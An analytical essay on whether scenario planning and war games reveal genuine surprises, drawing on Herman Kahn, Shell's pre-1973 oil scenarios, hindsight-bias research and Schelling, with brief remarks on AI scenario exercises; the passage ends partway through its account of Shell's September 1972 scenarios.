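# Do scenarios reveal surprises? Evidence from Shell, war games and foresight research, and what it implies for AI scenario exercises

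## Scenarios, war games and what counts as revealing a surprise

In scenario planning, planners write several accounts of how the future could unfold and test an organisation's plans against each one. The method grew out of American nuclear strategy in the 1950s, and large companies adopted it from the late 1960s. War games, in which people play the opposing sides, are a related and much older military method. People who run these exercises often say that, besides providing practice, a good one reveals problems nobody in the organisation had noticed. People who worry about advanced AI now run scenario exercises in the same hope. Whether the historical record supports that hope depends partly on what counts as success.

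### The exercises

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, often with a number. The authority that runs a large container port might forecast that traffic will grow by 3% next year, with a one-in-five chance of a fall. A scenario is a written account of one way the future could unfold. It is usually one of a set and is not presented as the single expected outcome. The port's planners might describe how the closure of a distant canal sends ships to a rival harbour, which then deepens its channel and keeps the business.

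In a war game, people play opposing sides and their decisions shape what happens next. One team would run the port, another the rival harbour, and an umpire would work out which shipping lines each wins. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game. The port's managers would take roles, hear that the crane software has stopped, and talk through what each of them would do. A red team is a group that acts as the adversary or argues against the organisation's plans. The port might hire outsiders to break into its control room or to challenge the case for a new terminal.

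These overlap a good deal, since a war game needs an opening scenario and a red team often plays the enemy in it. The boundary between scenarios and forecasts causes more trouble. *Scenarios Overview*, the introduction to a set of energy scenarios for Pennsylvania, makes the usual distinction that a forecast is about what will happen and a scenario is about what could. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so their work holds up well until the world changes in a major way, and then it fails when failure does the most harm. Scenario planners therefore base the case for their method on the changes that forecasters miss.

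Many of them also refuse to attach probabilities to their scenarios because they think a number makes a scenario look like a forecast. Millett (2009) disagrees in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, drawing on more than 100 projects, most of which used probabilities. In his experience, executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking, and having to state a probability makes them explain their reasoning. A planner who never says how likely a scenario is has made no prediction that could be wrong, and so cannot later claim to have predicted what happened.

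### From nuclear strategy to corporate planning

Herman Kahn, who is most often credited with the scenario method, joined the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, as a mathematical physicist in 1947. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts that he became an expert in estimating probabilities by computer simulation and then grew wary of it. In a 1957 survey, he and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated "statistical uncertainty", which calculation can handle, from "real uncertainty", which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives. Kahn used scenarios for real uncertainty. Each scenario was meant to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. In 1961 he left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, which soon sold studies of the future to companies.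 *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener in 1967, became an unexpected bestseller, and nearly 100 multinationals sponsored the corporate study that Hudson began in 1969. Two planners from the oil company Shell, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, learned the method at Hudson; *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, places them in an exercise there in 1967. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) also traces the method to France, where Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice at the same time, and notes that Newland and Wack knew both.

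Millett explains that Wack and Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events to a description of an alternative future state, whatever steps led there. This makes a scenario harder to check. Events can contradict a sequence at any step, but a description of the end state doesn't specify the steps, so a later reader has more freedom to find a resemblance to what happened.

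Kahn promised less than some of his successors did. He and Wiener called their central projection "surprise-free", but added that thirty-three years without political and technological surprises would be very surprising.

### Prediction, preparation and discovery

People who praise scenarios tend to conflate three claims: that a scenario predicted an event, that it prepared people for the event so that they coped better, and that it showed them a problem they had not seen.

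A scenario exercise can predict an event, prepare people or discover something new without doing the others. A port that rehearses a software failure may handle a power cut well, though nobody predicted the power cut. A planner may correctly predict a strike in a memo that no manager opens, so the prediction prepares nobody. Planners may also write down a danger that everyone at the port already talks about, and they could be right, and even useful, without discovering anything. Each claim also needs different evidence. Showing that an exercise predicted something requires a dated text that commits its author to an expectation. Showing that it prepared people requires some idea of how the same people would have done without it, which is usually missing. Showing that it discovered something requires knowing what people believed before it began.

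Writing about Shell easily merges these claims. The company's planners produced a famous set of scenarios in 1972, the year before an Arab oil embargo sharply raised prices. An article in strategy+business describes how clearly Shell "saw the energy crisis in 1972", and Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, state the anticipation as a fact in their title but soften it to "seemed" in their summary. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former member of Shell's scenario team and a former Shell executive, make all three claims or something near them within one paragraph. They say that Newland and Wack had "to some extent envisioned" the crises, that Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction, and that scenarios open executives' minds to developments they could not previously conceive or perceive. *Ghost in a Shell* is much less admiring and describes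 the later retelling of Wack's success as "mythologization". Admiral Chester Nimitz made a similar claim for war games when he remarked that those played before the war had left almost nothing in the Pacific war to surprise the US Navy.

Discoveries can be divided further by who already knew about the problem. Suppose silt is slowly closing the port's main channel, and an exercise ends with the board dredging it. The exercise looks equally successful whether nobody had noticed the silt, the harbour pilots had known for years but the board had not heard, or the board had received a report last spring and done nothing. But it added to human knowledge only in the first case. In the second, the board learned something it could have learned just as well by talking to a pilot. In the third, the board became more attentive to the problem or more willing to spend money on it.

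Here, a surprise is an event or problem that the people responsible had not seriously considered beforehand. A neglected problem is one that receives much less attention than its importance warrants, whether or not someone has already named it. The silt is a neglected problem in all three cases. Writers on foresight often blur these definitions. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) lists the financial crisis of 2007, Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election as largely unforeseen. But the two votes were scheduled and had only a few possible results. People misjudged the odds or failed to plan for one result, which is different from never having thought of it. The paper also discusses "unknown unknowns", events that may arrive without any visible basis in the present. These are the hardest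 test for any exercise that begins from what its participants know.

### Hindsight bias

Participants' later recollections cannot settle which of these things happened, because people who know an outcome tend to overstate how foreseeable it was. This tendency is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper). He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read an account without an ending. Others read it with one of four endings, which Fischhoff presented as true whether or not it was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the information in the passage.

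Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won also raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory, from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

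The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they had read. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Something similar can happen to anyone who reads an old scenario document knowing how things turned out. The paragraph that resembles later events stands out, and the rest seems unimportant.

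Hindsight bias is probably real and, on average, modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of .17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the earlier figure once both are on the same scale. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants and a larger effect (0.60), and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025. Even a modest bias matters when people are judging whether a loosely worded paragraph "fits" what happened.

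In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three layers of the bias, which a summary by the Kellogg School of Management (2012) describes in everyday words as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen", and the belief that one could have seen it coming. A planner can sincerely express all three in a memoir. Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias. For an old set of scenarios, that suggests asking which ones people would now praise if events had gone the other way.

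### Six questions to ask of any success

A claim that an exercise revealed something deserves belief to the extent that it survives these questions.

1. Did someone record the idea before the event? A dated document is good evidence. A later interview or memoir is open to hindsight bias.
2. Was it specific? "Oil supplies may become less secure" fits almost any decade. A statement that names the actors, the mechanism and a rough date could have turned out wrong.
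3. To whom was it new? Answering this means looking at what colleagues, rivals and outside specialists were writing at the time, which admirers of an exercise seldom do.
4. Did the exercise produce the idea, or did earlier analysis? Planners often arrive with their best idea already worked out and use the scenario to present it. The exercise may then deserve credit for spreading the idea, though not for finding it.
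5. Did anyone act on it? A warning that managers reject was still a warning, so inaction does not disprove discovery. It does weaken any claim that the exercise prepared the organisation.
6. How many misses and false alarms stand beside it? A miss is an important event that no scenario in the set contained. A false alarm is a warning about something that then does not happen.

People skip the last question most often, perhaps because successes make better stories. Wright and colleagues observe that anecdotes of success in particular circumstances are not enough evidence that a method works in general. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios, each vague enough to have an independent 10% chance of seeming to fit later events. The chance that none of them fits is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the team has about a 65% chance of at least one apparent success even if it has no insight.

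A long-running scenario programme can produce far more than ten scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates at Shell between 1971 and 2013. If we count only one scenario from each round and give each the same 10% chance of appearing to fit, the chance of at least one apparent success rises to 97%. Hindsight bias also raises this chance. If knowing the outcome makes readers twice as likely to see a fit, so that each of the original ten scenarios has a 20% chance, the team has an 89% chance of at least one apparent success.

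If the ten scenarios are specific enough that each has only a 1% chance of fitting by luck, the chance of at least one lucky match falls to about 10%. An observer might start out thinking that a team is equally likely to have real foresight or none, and that a team with foresight would score a match nine times in ten. This observer should put the chance of real foresight at only 58% after a match among the vague scenarios, compared with 90% after a match among the specific ones.

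The 65% figure assumes that the scenarios are independent, which is a simplification, so the true chance could be lower or higher. If the ten scenarios are near copies of each other, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance falls towards 10%. If no two of them could fit the same events, their separate 10% chances add up to 100%, and one apparent success is certain. Planners usually try to make the scenarios in a set differ, so real sets are probably closer to the second case.

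Scenario planners don't claim that their scenarios will come true, so it is fair not to count a scenario that doesn't as a failure, as long as one that does isn't counted as a successful prediction. If one scenario in ten comes true, anyone who counts it as a prediction must count the other nine as predictions too. When planners pressed managers to act on a warning and the event never happened, the warning was a false alarm, which may have wasted money and made managers less likely to listen to the next one.

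## Why a scenario might, or might not, show its authors something new

Kahn thought that writing a scenario could teach its authors something, even though it contains only what they put into it. He called scenarios "strange aids to thought" that supply "ersatz experience". Vector's *Facing the Strategic Sublime* (2022) quotes both phrases in arguing that stories help planners face what is in their blind spots.

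Writing a scenario can show people something new because they hold many beliefs they have never compared. A port manager may know that the tugs need four hours' notice and that the emergency plan has a tug alongside within the hour, but not see the conflict until someone asks her to write out what would happen during a fire. The case for scenarios rests mostly on problems like this one, which people haven't considered but could work out from what they already know. The doubts concern problems they couldn't have worked out, or that the exercise itself excluded.

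### Details and interests

Kahn argued for detail in his 1962 book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) lists five advantages Kahn saw in the method, including that it forces an analyst to deal with details and interactions that abstract treatment tends to lose. In one of Kahn's sketches, a Soviet general tells Nikita Khrushchev that pressing three hundred buttons offers a good chance of attacking America and escaping unharmed. Khrushchev imagines telephoning the order to fire. The officer who answers complains of a bad line and, when Khrushchev threatens to have him boiled in oil, thanks him for the order not to fire. The sketch is a joke, but it shows that the general's calculation left out the need for somebody to obey the order.

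For this to count as discovery, the plan must really have a gap, and writing out the sequence must show the author that gap. The author must also treat the gap as a fact about the plan, when it would be easy to write past it by inventing a helpful official or a spare part that arrives on time. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, describes a test meant to prevent this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and trouble writing it counts against the proposal. The group thinks many proposals for managing AI as capable as people fail this test. How strict the test is depends on who judges whether the scenario is plausible, and that is often the scenario's own author.

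Considering what other parties want can reveal a different kind of problem. Suppose one shipping line's traffic through the port has grown by 3% a year for a decade. A planner who only extends the trend will see nothing wrong, but one who asks what the line's owners want may learn that they have bought a terminal at the rival harbour and will soon earn more by sending ships there. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes Shell's planners studying "the characters on the stage" in this way, most famously the oil-exporting countries that had reasons to hold back production.

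The method depends on identifying each party's interests correctly. Wack warned against assuming that oil producers shared the values of oil consumers. Wright and colleagues report that workshop participants often confuse power with interest, for instance by assuming that a prime minister will care about a regional dispute because she could settle it. A planner who makes such a mistake will miss a real conflict or find a false one.

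### Opponents, and the limit on a single mind

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining and later won a Nobel prize, made the best-known statement of what imagination cannot do. *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes at length from his 1987 chapter on war games. Schelling thinks careful analysis could in principle produce any insight that a game does, though he grants that games hold people's attention, that players learn the streets of Berlin faster than they would from a map, and that playing a role frees them to mock their own government's policies. He then offers what he calls an "impossibility theorem", which states that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

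Schelling meant the line as the reason to play games, although quoted alone it sounds like a reason to give up on imagining the future. If the port's managers write both sides of a contest with the rival harbour, the rival can make only the moves they think of. Someone else playing the rival might cut her fees in the week the port's cranes are out for repair, and the managers would have to deal with an idea none of them had. This works if she thinks differently from the designer, the rules let her act on her ideas, and someone records what she did. Acting the part may also matter. Wright and colleagues cite research that favours role-playing over merely thinking about a role.

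Opponents extend the limit further when they think differently from one another. Suppose each of five players has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular danger. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If they trained together and think alike, it stays near 20%. A danger that would occur to none of them stays off the list however long they play.

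Early games at RAND suggest that the choice of players matters a lot. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes rival "Cold War Games" in the early 1950s, in which RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and its social scientists held back. An observer who watched only one division play would have drawn a lesson about nuclear war that the other division's games contradicted. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* credits a 1961 game with the idea for the hotline between the American and Soviet leaders. That is the sort of discovery Schelling had in mind, but a brochure promoting RAND's games is weak evidence about who thought of the hotline first.

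### Starting from the failure

Some exercises tell participants that the bad outcome has already happened and ask them how. The hope is that they will look for causes of failure instead of defending the plan. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends a version of this, in which a company asks what would have to be true for a given outcome to occur. It also describes financial modellers who relied on a few years of data before the financial crisis. Had they asked why the recent past might mislead them, they would have remembered the Asian collapse of the late 1990s, the property slump of the early 1990s and the stock market crash of 1987. This would have been well worth doing, but it would have reminded them of things they already knew, and the same is probably true of much of what this method finds.

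Galison describes a far more ambitious attempt. The American government planned to bury nuclear waste in New Mexico and needed markers that would warn people away for 10,000 years. Around 1990, a group of futurists assumed that someone would break in anyway and wrote ten stories about why, with instructions to "let all things be considered". The stories were set between the year 2091 and the 13th millennium, and all but one ended in a catastrophic release of radiation. In the story they placed first, a feminist society has rejected "masculine" science, and a mining company reads the warnings and doesn't believe them. In another, a cult called the Markuhnians, after the philosophers Herbert Marcuse and Thomas Kuhn, digs for sacred scrolls.

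The stories were bold, but they illustrated a known requirement more than they added one, because the marker designers already knew that a warning must be heeded as well as understood. A few people imagined these ten thousand years of possible futures in about 1990, and they took the culprits from academic quarrels of their own day. They had permission to be strange, but they were still subject to Schelling's limit, that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

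### The plausibility filter

An idea can also occur to someone and still not reach the final scenarios. Schelling described how this happens in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He thought the American government had been unusually alert in 1941 but had "expected wrong". It was so busy thinking through obvious Japanese moves that it neglected to hedge against the one Japan chose. Planners, he wrote, confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility that nobody has studied looks strange and therefore improbable, so people feel no need to study it.

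A scenario exercise could break this circle by making people study something strange, but its authors usually keep only scenarios they consider plausible. Wright and colleagues explain that, in the most common workshop method, a scenario is plausible if the group agrees it is broadly reasonable, and that junior participants may keep quiet about views their seniors would dislike. Wack says that managers who see only possibilities that look alien to them will probably feel threatened and reject the whole set, so he advised including one scenario that matches what they already believe. A planner who wants managers to listen may therefore deliberately drop the best idea.

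Some authors try to consider a wider range of outcomes. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, which its authors chose to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) describes "possibilistic thinking", in which planners imagine outcomes outside the expected range and focus on their impact instead of their probability.

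Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for this approach in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility has to take some probability away from the old ones. Shackle proposed judging each outcome by how hard it is to believe. People can then add a new possibility without changing the score of any other, which suits cases where nobody can list every possibility. But this doesn't remove the filter, because people find it hardest to believe in things they have never thought about.

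Without the filter, planners would have no way to choose among endless strange possibilities. But they have to judge what is strange using the same beliefs they are trying to test.

### What the designer fixes in advance

A common way to build scenarios is to choose two main uncertainties, give each two outcomes, and write one story for each of the four combinations. Suppose the port's planners begin with ten uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, which makes 1,024 combinations. Each story's outcomes for the two chosen uncertainties fit 256 of those combinations, and the author picks one of them to write about. If the next surprise comes from one of the other eight uncertainties, the four stories may not include it.

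Wack tried a grid like this at Shell's French company in 1970. Natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the French government would open the oil market or leave it alone. He wrote that the grid produced a set of "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. Starting from it, he then studied how the uncertainties affected one another and learned that some questions that had seemed open were settled.

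*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about catastrophic risks from AI, discusses methods that generate scenarios from chosen "strategic parameters". Planners can cover more possibilities by adding parameters, but the scenarios still cannot vary in anything the planners leave off the list.

Game designers have even more control. H. A. DeWeerd, who built scenarios at RAND, observed in 1974 that designers frequently start with the crisis they want and then fill in a background that makes it credible. The blog post *DeWeerd* (2007) summarises his article. People can learn about responding to the crisis from such a game, but not whether they have picked the right crisis. During play, an umpire decides what the players' moves achieve. The editors of the *Naval War College Review* (2014), introducing an article by the war-gaming professor Stephen Downes-Martin, warn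 that pressure from a game's sponsor, the director's superiors and the players can undermine its integrity.

Players do sometimes resist the organisers' plans. In an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, a participant in early crisis games recalls that the organisers tried to push both teams towards aggressive action. They set up one game to study the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers because they expected the war to turn nuclear almost at once. After many games, not much had ever happened there. The players' restraint surprised the organisers, although people in a game may be more or less restrained than a government in a crisis.

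### Why detail persuades

Detail has a cost. Imagine a scenario in which a canal closes, ships divert to the rival harbour, the rival deepens its channel, and so on through eight steps until the port goes bankrupt. Suppose each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is the product of the eight:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

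If a scenario has eight steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 17% chance of happening. Adding a ninth step at 80% would lower that to 13%. For the eight-step scenario to have an even chance, each step would need to be about 92% likely.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone, but can be more "representative", meaning closer to what people expect the world to look like. "The canal closes, the ships go elsewhere and the port goes bankrupt" can seem more likely than "The port goes bankrupt" because it includes a cause. People judge how well the causes fit together when they should be counting the steps that could fail. Writing a scenario can have this effect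 too. Wright and colleagues warn that authors may become too confident in a sequence because they have imagined it, though they note that writing several different sequences may help.

Some of this effect is legitimate. A manager who hasn't thought of the canal might give the port a 2% chance of bankruptcy, then raise that to 5% after reading the story. She may be right to, because she has learned of a route to bankruptcy she had overlooked. But she would be wrong to think the story more likely than bankruptcy itself, because the chance of bankruptcy also includes all the other ways it could happen.

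### When an improbable story still exposes a real problem

Scenario planners can reply that a story needn't be probable to be useful. They often point to how an organisation coped afterwards. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the claim that Wack's scenarios helped Shell cope better. This defends scenarios as a way to prepare, but to defend them as a way to discover something new, planners have to argue that an unlikely story can lead its authors to a problem that is real whether or not the story happens.

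Sometimes it plainly can. Suppose the crane software fails at the seventh step of the port's story, and the authors realise that nobody can work the cranes by hand. That is true today, with the canal open, and an engineer can confirm it in an afternoon, so the 17% no longer matters. The reply holds when the problem already exists, or would arise in many different ways, and someone can check it without relying on the story.

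It is much weaker when the problem exists only at the end of the chain. If the danger is that the rival harbour buys the port in year eight, after winning all the traffic, then the story's probability matters a great deal. Planners may still want a precaution if it's cheap. Spending £1 million to prevent a £100 million loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But a team can invent unlikely disasters faster than anyone can pay for precautions, and choosing among them requires judging how likely each one is.

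Shell's planners included one scenario in their 1972 set because it was improbable. In this scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", oil supply kept up with demand. According to Wack, that required explorers to find huge reserves everywhere at once, producing countries to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no war or accident to disturb a system with no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each oil province. Even with only three provinces, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3% if the outcomes were independent. The company's existing plans depended on something like this, and the scenario made that hard for managers to ignore. But the planners already believed a disruption was coming and wrote the scenario to convince others, so if anyone learned something new from it, it was the managers.

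### What the evidence should look like

These arguments have different consequences for the historical and experimental record.

- If writing out detail produces discoveries, most of them should be gaps in plans that already existed, such as an order nobody has authority to give. Entirely new kinds of event should be rare.
- Studying interests should help most where a few identifiable actors are in conflict. It should help much less with accidents, or with the timing of anything.
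- If opponents are what matters, games with free and varied players should turn up more than scenarios written by one team, and the records should trace the new idea to a player's move and not to the opening briefing.
- Asking people to explain an assumed failure should give longer lists of causes. Whether the lists contain anything the group did not already know is a separate matter, which an experiment has to measure separately.
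- Schelling's limit implies that misses will cluster. An organisation's scenarios should all omit the same things, and so should those of rivals who hire similar people.
- If plausibility filters out the best ideas, some of them should survive in early drafts, minutes or the memories of junior staff. Managers should resist most strongly the scenarios that differ most from their own view.
- Where planners used a two-by-two grid, later surprises should often come from something that all four scenarios held constant.
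- If designers and umpires control the outcome, games should tend to confirm what their sponsors expected, and somebody should overrule or explain away the awkward results.
- Detailed scenarios should almost never come true as a whole, and people should nonetheless grow more confident in them after writing them.
- If improbable stories are useful anyway, there should be cases in which an exercise led people to fix a weakness that they could confirm at the time, even though the events in the story never happened.

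## What Shell's planners wrote before October 1973

Shell's planners left enough documents to check some of these expectations. The best-known account of their work is Wack's 1985 article, which he wrote after retiring from Shell, while advising other management teams on scenarios. Historians who have since read the planners' papers, and a former colleague who has quoted Shell's scenario books by date and page, disagree with Wack on several points. The papers also have gaps. Fosbrook points out that former members of Shell's scenario team donated the archive, and *Ghost in a Shell* notes that many documents in it have no author or date.

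### From the year 2000 to the first scenarios

In December 1967, Shell's Studies and Policies Division produced a survey of energy and world politics for the years 1985 to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* describes the survey's two scenarios, which the planners adapted from their exercise at Kahn's Hudson Institute. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continues, raw materials stay plentiful, and poorer countries are frustrated but powerless. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments of both producing and consuming countries intervene in the oil business, supplies tighten, and the big oil companies decline as the big coal companies had.

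It is uncertain how clearly the planners foresaw a price shock at this stage. Wack recalled that one of Shell's studies of the year 2000 predicted a switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market, with abrupt changes in the oil price. The sentence Fosbrook quotes from the 1967 survey is much milder, forecasting an "eventual downturn" in the growth of the oil business that might well come at or soon after the end of the century. Both accounts could be accurate, since Shell ran several studies and a long survey can contain more than one idea. *Ghost in a Shell* gives the core insight of the 1967 work as "political decisions might control production levels", but for the phrase it cites a Shell document from 1984, after two oil crises had shown which of the survey's ideas mattered.

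*‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull 2022) draws on Wack's papers and British government records. It describes a report on the year 2000 in which Newland calculated that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then. Newland thought the industry was unlikely to supply this without provoking geopolitical tensions, and warned that producing countries might nationalise their oil. Turnbull goes further in his summary of the article, saying that in the late 1960s Shell predicted an embargo. But the report he describes is about assertive governments and nationalisation, not an embargo.

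Shell next asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning. According to Wack, the exercise found that the world would soon have almost no spare capacity to produce oil, and that the Persian Gulf would have to supply whatever other regions could not. Meeting that demand would deplete Middle Eastern reserves quickly, so the producers would not allow it. By limiting output, they might control the world energy market for 10 to 15 years. Only something close to a lasting worldwide depression would keep the price from rising substantially.

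If Wack remembered these findings correctly, the planners had almost their whole argument before Shell decided in 1971 to try scenario planning. But he quotes nothing from the studies, and a paper from January 1971 suggests the planners were less confident. It estimated the "government take", the money that producing governments would collect on each barrel. Jefferson and Voudouris (2011), in *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning*, list it as paper PL/52, covering 1970 to 1985. It included a section on writing scenarios, but according to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, the planners apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985.

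Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, adds that he had given the company's chairman a private guess of $10 to $12. He cites no document for this. It may be true, but it deserves the same caution as Wack's recollections.

The accounts also disagree about the first full scenarios. Wack describes four from 1971:

- a surprise-free scenario that continued Shell's existing forecasts
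- one in which producing governments tripled their take and economic growth slowed
- one in which growth was only half as fast as in the first
- one in which coal and nuclear power displaced some oil

Turnbull found three scenarios in a June 1971 presentation: continued growth, a crisis caused by producers' taxes and nationalism, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. He places the tripling of producers' tax take in the surprise-free scenario, whereas Wack places it in the second. At least one document probably had four scenarios, because Jefferson cites a 1971 "Scenario IV" and compares its energy demand with that of three others.

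The most likely explanation is that the set of scenarios changed during the year. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Newland and his colleague Henk Alkema had sent oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, and that the planners completed their first formal round in November. Turnbull may be describing the earlier set and Wack the later one. The timing also affects who deserves credit, since Turnbull attributes the June scenarios to Wack, who had only joined the London team that year. Jimmy Davidson, who had been head of planning, told Jefferson in 2011 that it "was not a one man show".

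None of these scenarios was very alarming. All four in Wack's list assumed that producing governments would collect more per barrel after 1975, when they were due to renegotiate the agreement they had reached with the oil companies in Tehran. Wack considered the set respectable but useless, because managers learned from it that several things might happen but not how to judge among the possibilities.

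### Why restricted supply looked predetermined

Between the 1971 scenarios and those of September 1972, the planners worked out which outcomes were impossible, starting with demand. Consuming countries' need for imported oil had grown by about one million barrels a day each year for many years, and then by about two million a day each year for a long period. The planners expected much larger yearly increases from the mid-1970s.

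One reason was America, where oil production had peaked and natural gas had been meeting the growth in energy demand. But regulators held down the price of gas, and gas production stopped growing in 1972. Companies expected nuclear power to replace coal, so they were opening too few coal mines, and utilities were building too few nuclear plants. America therefore had to import more oil to meet its growing demand. The other reason was Japan. Its economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its oil demand by about 20%, fast enough to double in less than four years.

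The planners then asked who would supply this oil. They expected most producing countries to reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976. In earlier disruptions, some producers had always been able to pump more, but soon there would be little spare capacity. A few countries around the Gulf could still expand production, so supply would depend on whether they chose to.

The planners considered each producer's interests. They calculated that Iran's reserves would grow until about 1975, as companies found more oil than they pumped, and then shrink. The number of years the reserves would last fell quickly in all the 1971 scenarios. Iran would therefore have good reason to stop expanding production and seek higher prices. Wack said that if the planners had been Iranian, they would have done the same.

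Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, and the oil companies' plans implied that it would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In every scenario except the one with low growth, its income would exceed what the government could usefully spend. The surplus would sit in foreign banks and lose value to inflation and devaluation, while oil left in the ground would probably hold its value. Wack quotes Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, making this argument in a trade newsletter of February 1972, seven months before the planners presented their new scenarios.

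Wack called a country's ability to spend oil income productively its "absorptive capacity". The planners compared this with each producer's reserves and found that no country had ample amounts of both. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for money, but not Saudi Arabia's reserves. A country with both might have pumped as much as consumers wanted. The countries most eager to sell more oil were unable to, so any increase had to come from countries with little reason to pump more.

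A higher price would make this worse. For example, a government that could usefully spend $20 million a day would have to sell 10 million barrels a day at $2 a barrel, but only 5 million at $4. Such a producer could therefore sell less as the price rose, whereas in most markets a higher price brings out more supply. The planners also thought consumers could not quickly turn to other fuels, since even a wartime crash programme would deliver none before the 1980s.

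Wack called such a consequence a "predetermined element", one that past events have already made nearly certain. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper basin of the Ganges. Someone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

The comparison with a flood fits the argument about spare capacity well. Oil fields and power stations take years to develop, so the planners could be fairly sure that spare capacity would shrink as long as demand kept growing. The comparison fits production less well, because governments could choose how much oil to pump. The planners inferred those choices from the producers' interests as Shell understood them, and they relied on the growth in demand that ordinary forecasters expected. They showed that the standard forecast was inconsistent,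 since it required oil that its owners had no good reason to sell. Some part of that forecast had to be wrong, but in principle it could have been the growth in demand.

Jefferson also writes that after 1973 the exporters with large surpluses had no serious trouble recycling their money into the world economy, contrary to what many people at Shell had expected. A government that cannot spend its income at home can still invest it abroad, so limited absorptive capacity gave Saudi Arabia a reason to hold back oil but did not force it to.

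### The scenarios of September 1972

Wack presented the new scenarios to Shell's top management in September 1972. The company's anniversary history, Shell (2013), calls this a three-hour performance and describes the six scenarios as a river forking into two streams, each dividing into three. But the river diagram that Turnbull reproduces comes from a document dated October 1974, a year after the crisis.

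In the first stream, the A family, a disruption in oil supply coincides with the 1975 renegotiation of the Tehran agreement. Prices rise substantially by the end of that year, and consuming countries suffer an economic shock. The three scenarios differ in the response, with companies and markets dealing with the shortage in A1 and governments stepping in to manage it in A2. Wack wrote that in A3 nobody finds a solution and an energy crisis follows. Turnbull says that in the third scenario state and market solve the crisis together, but the scenario book that followed supports Wack. Jefferson says its highest-priced scenario was called "Energy Crisis", and Wilkinson and Kupers summarise a scenario in which a late response sends prices spiralling.

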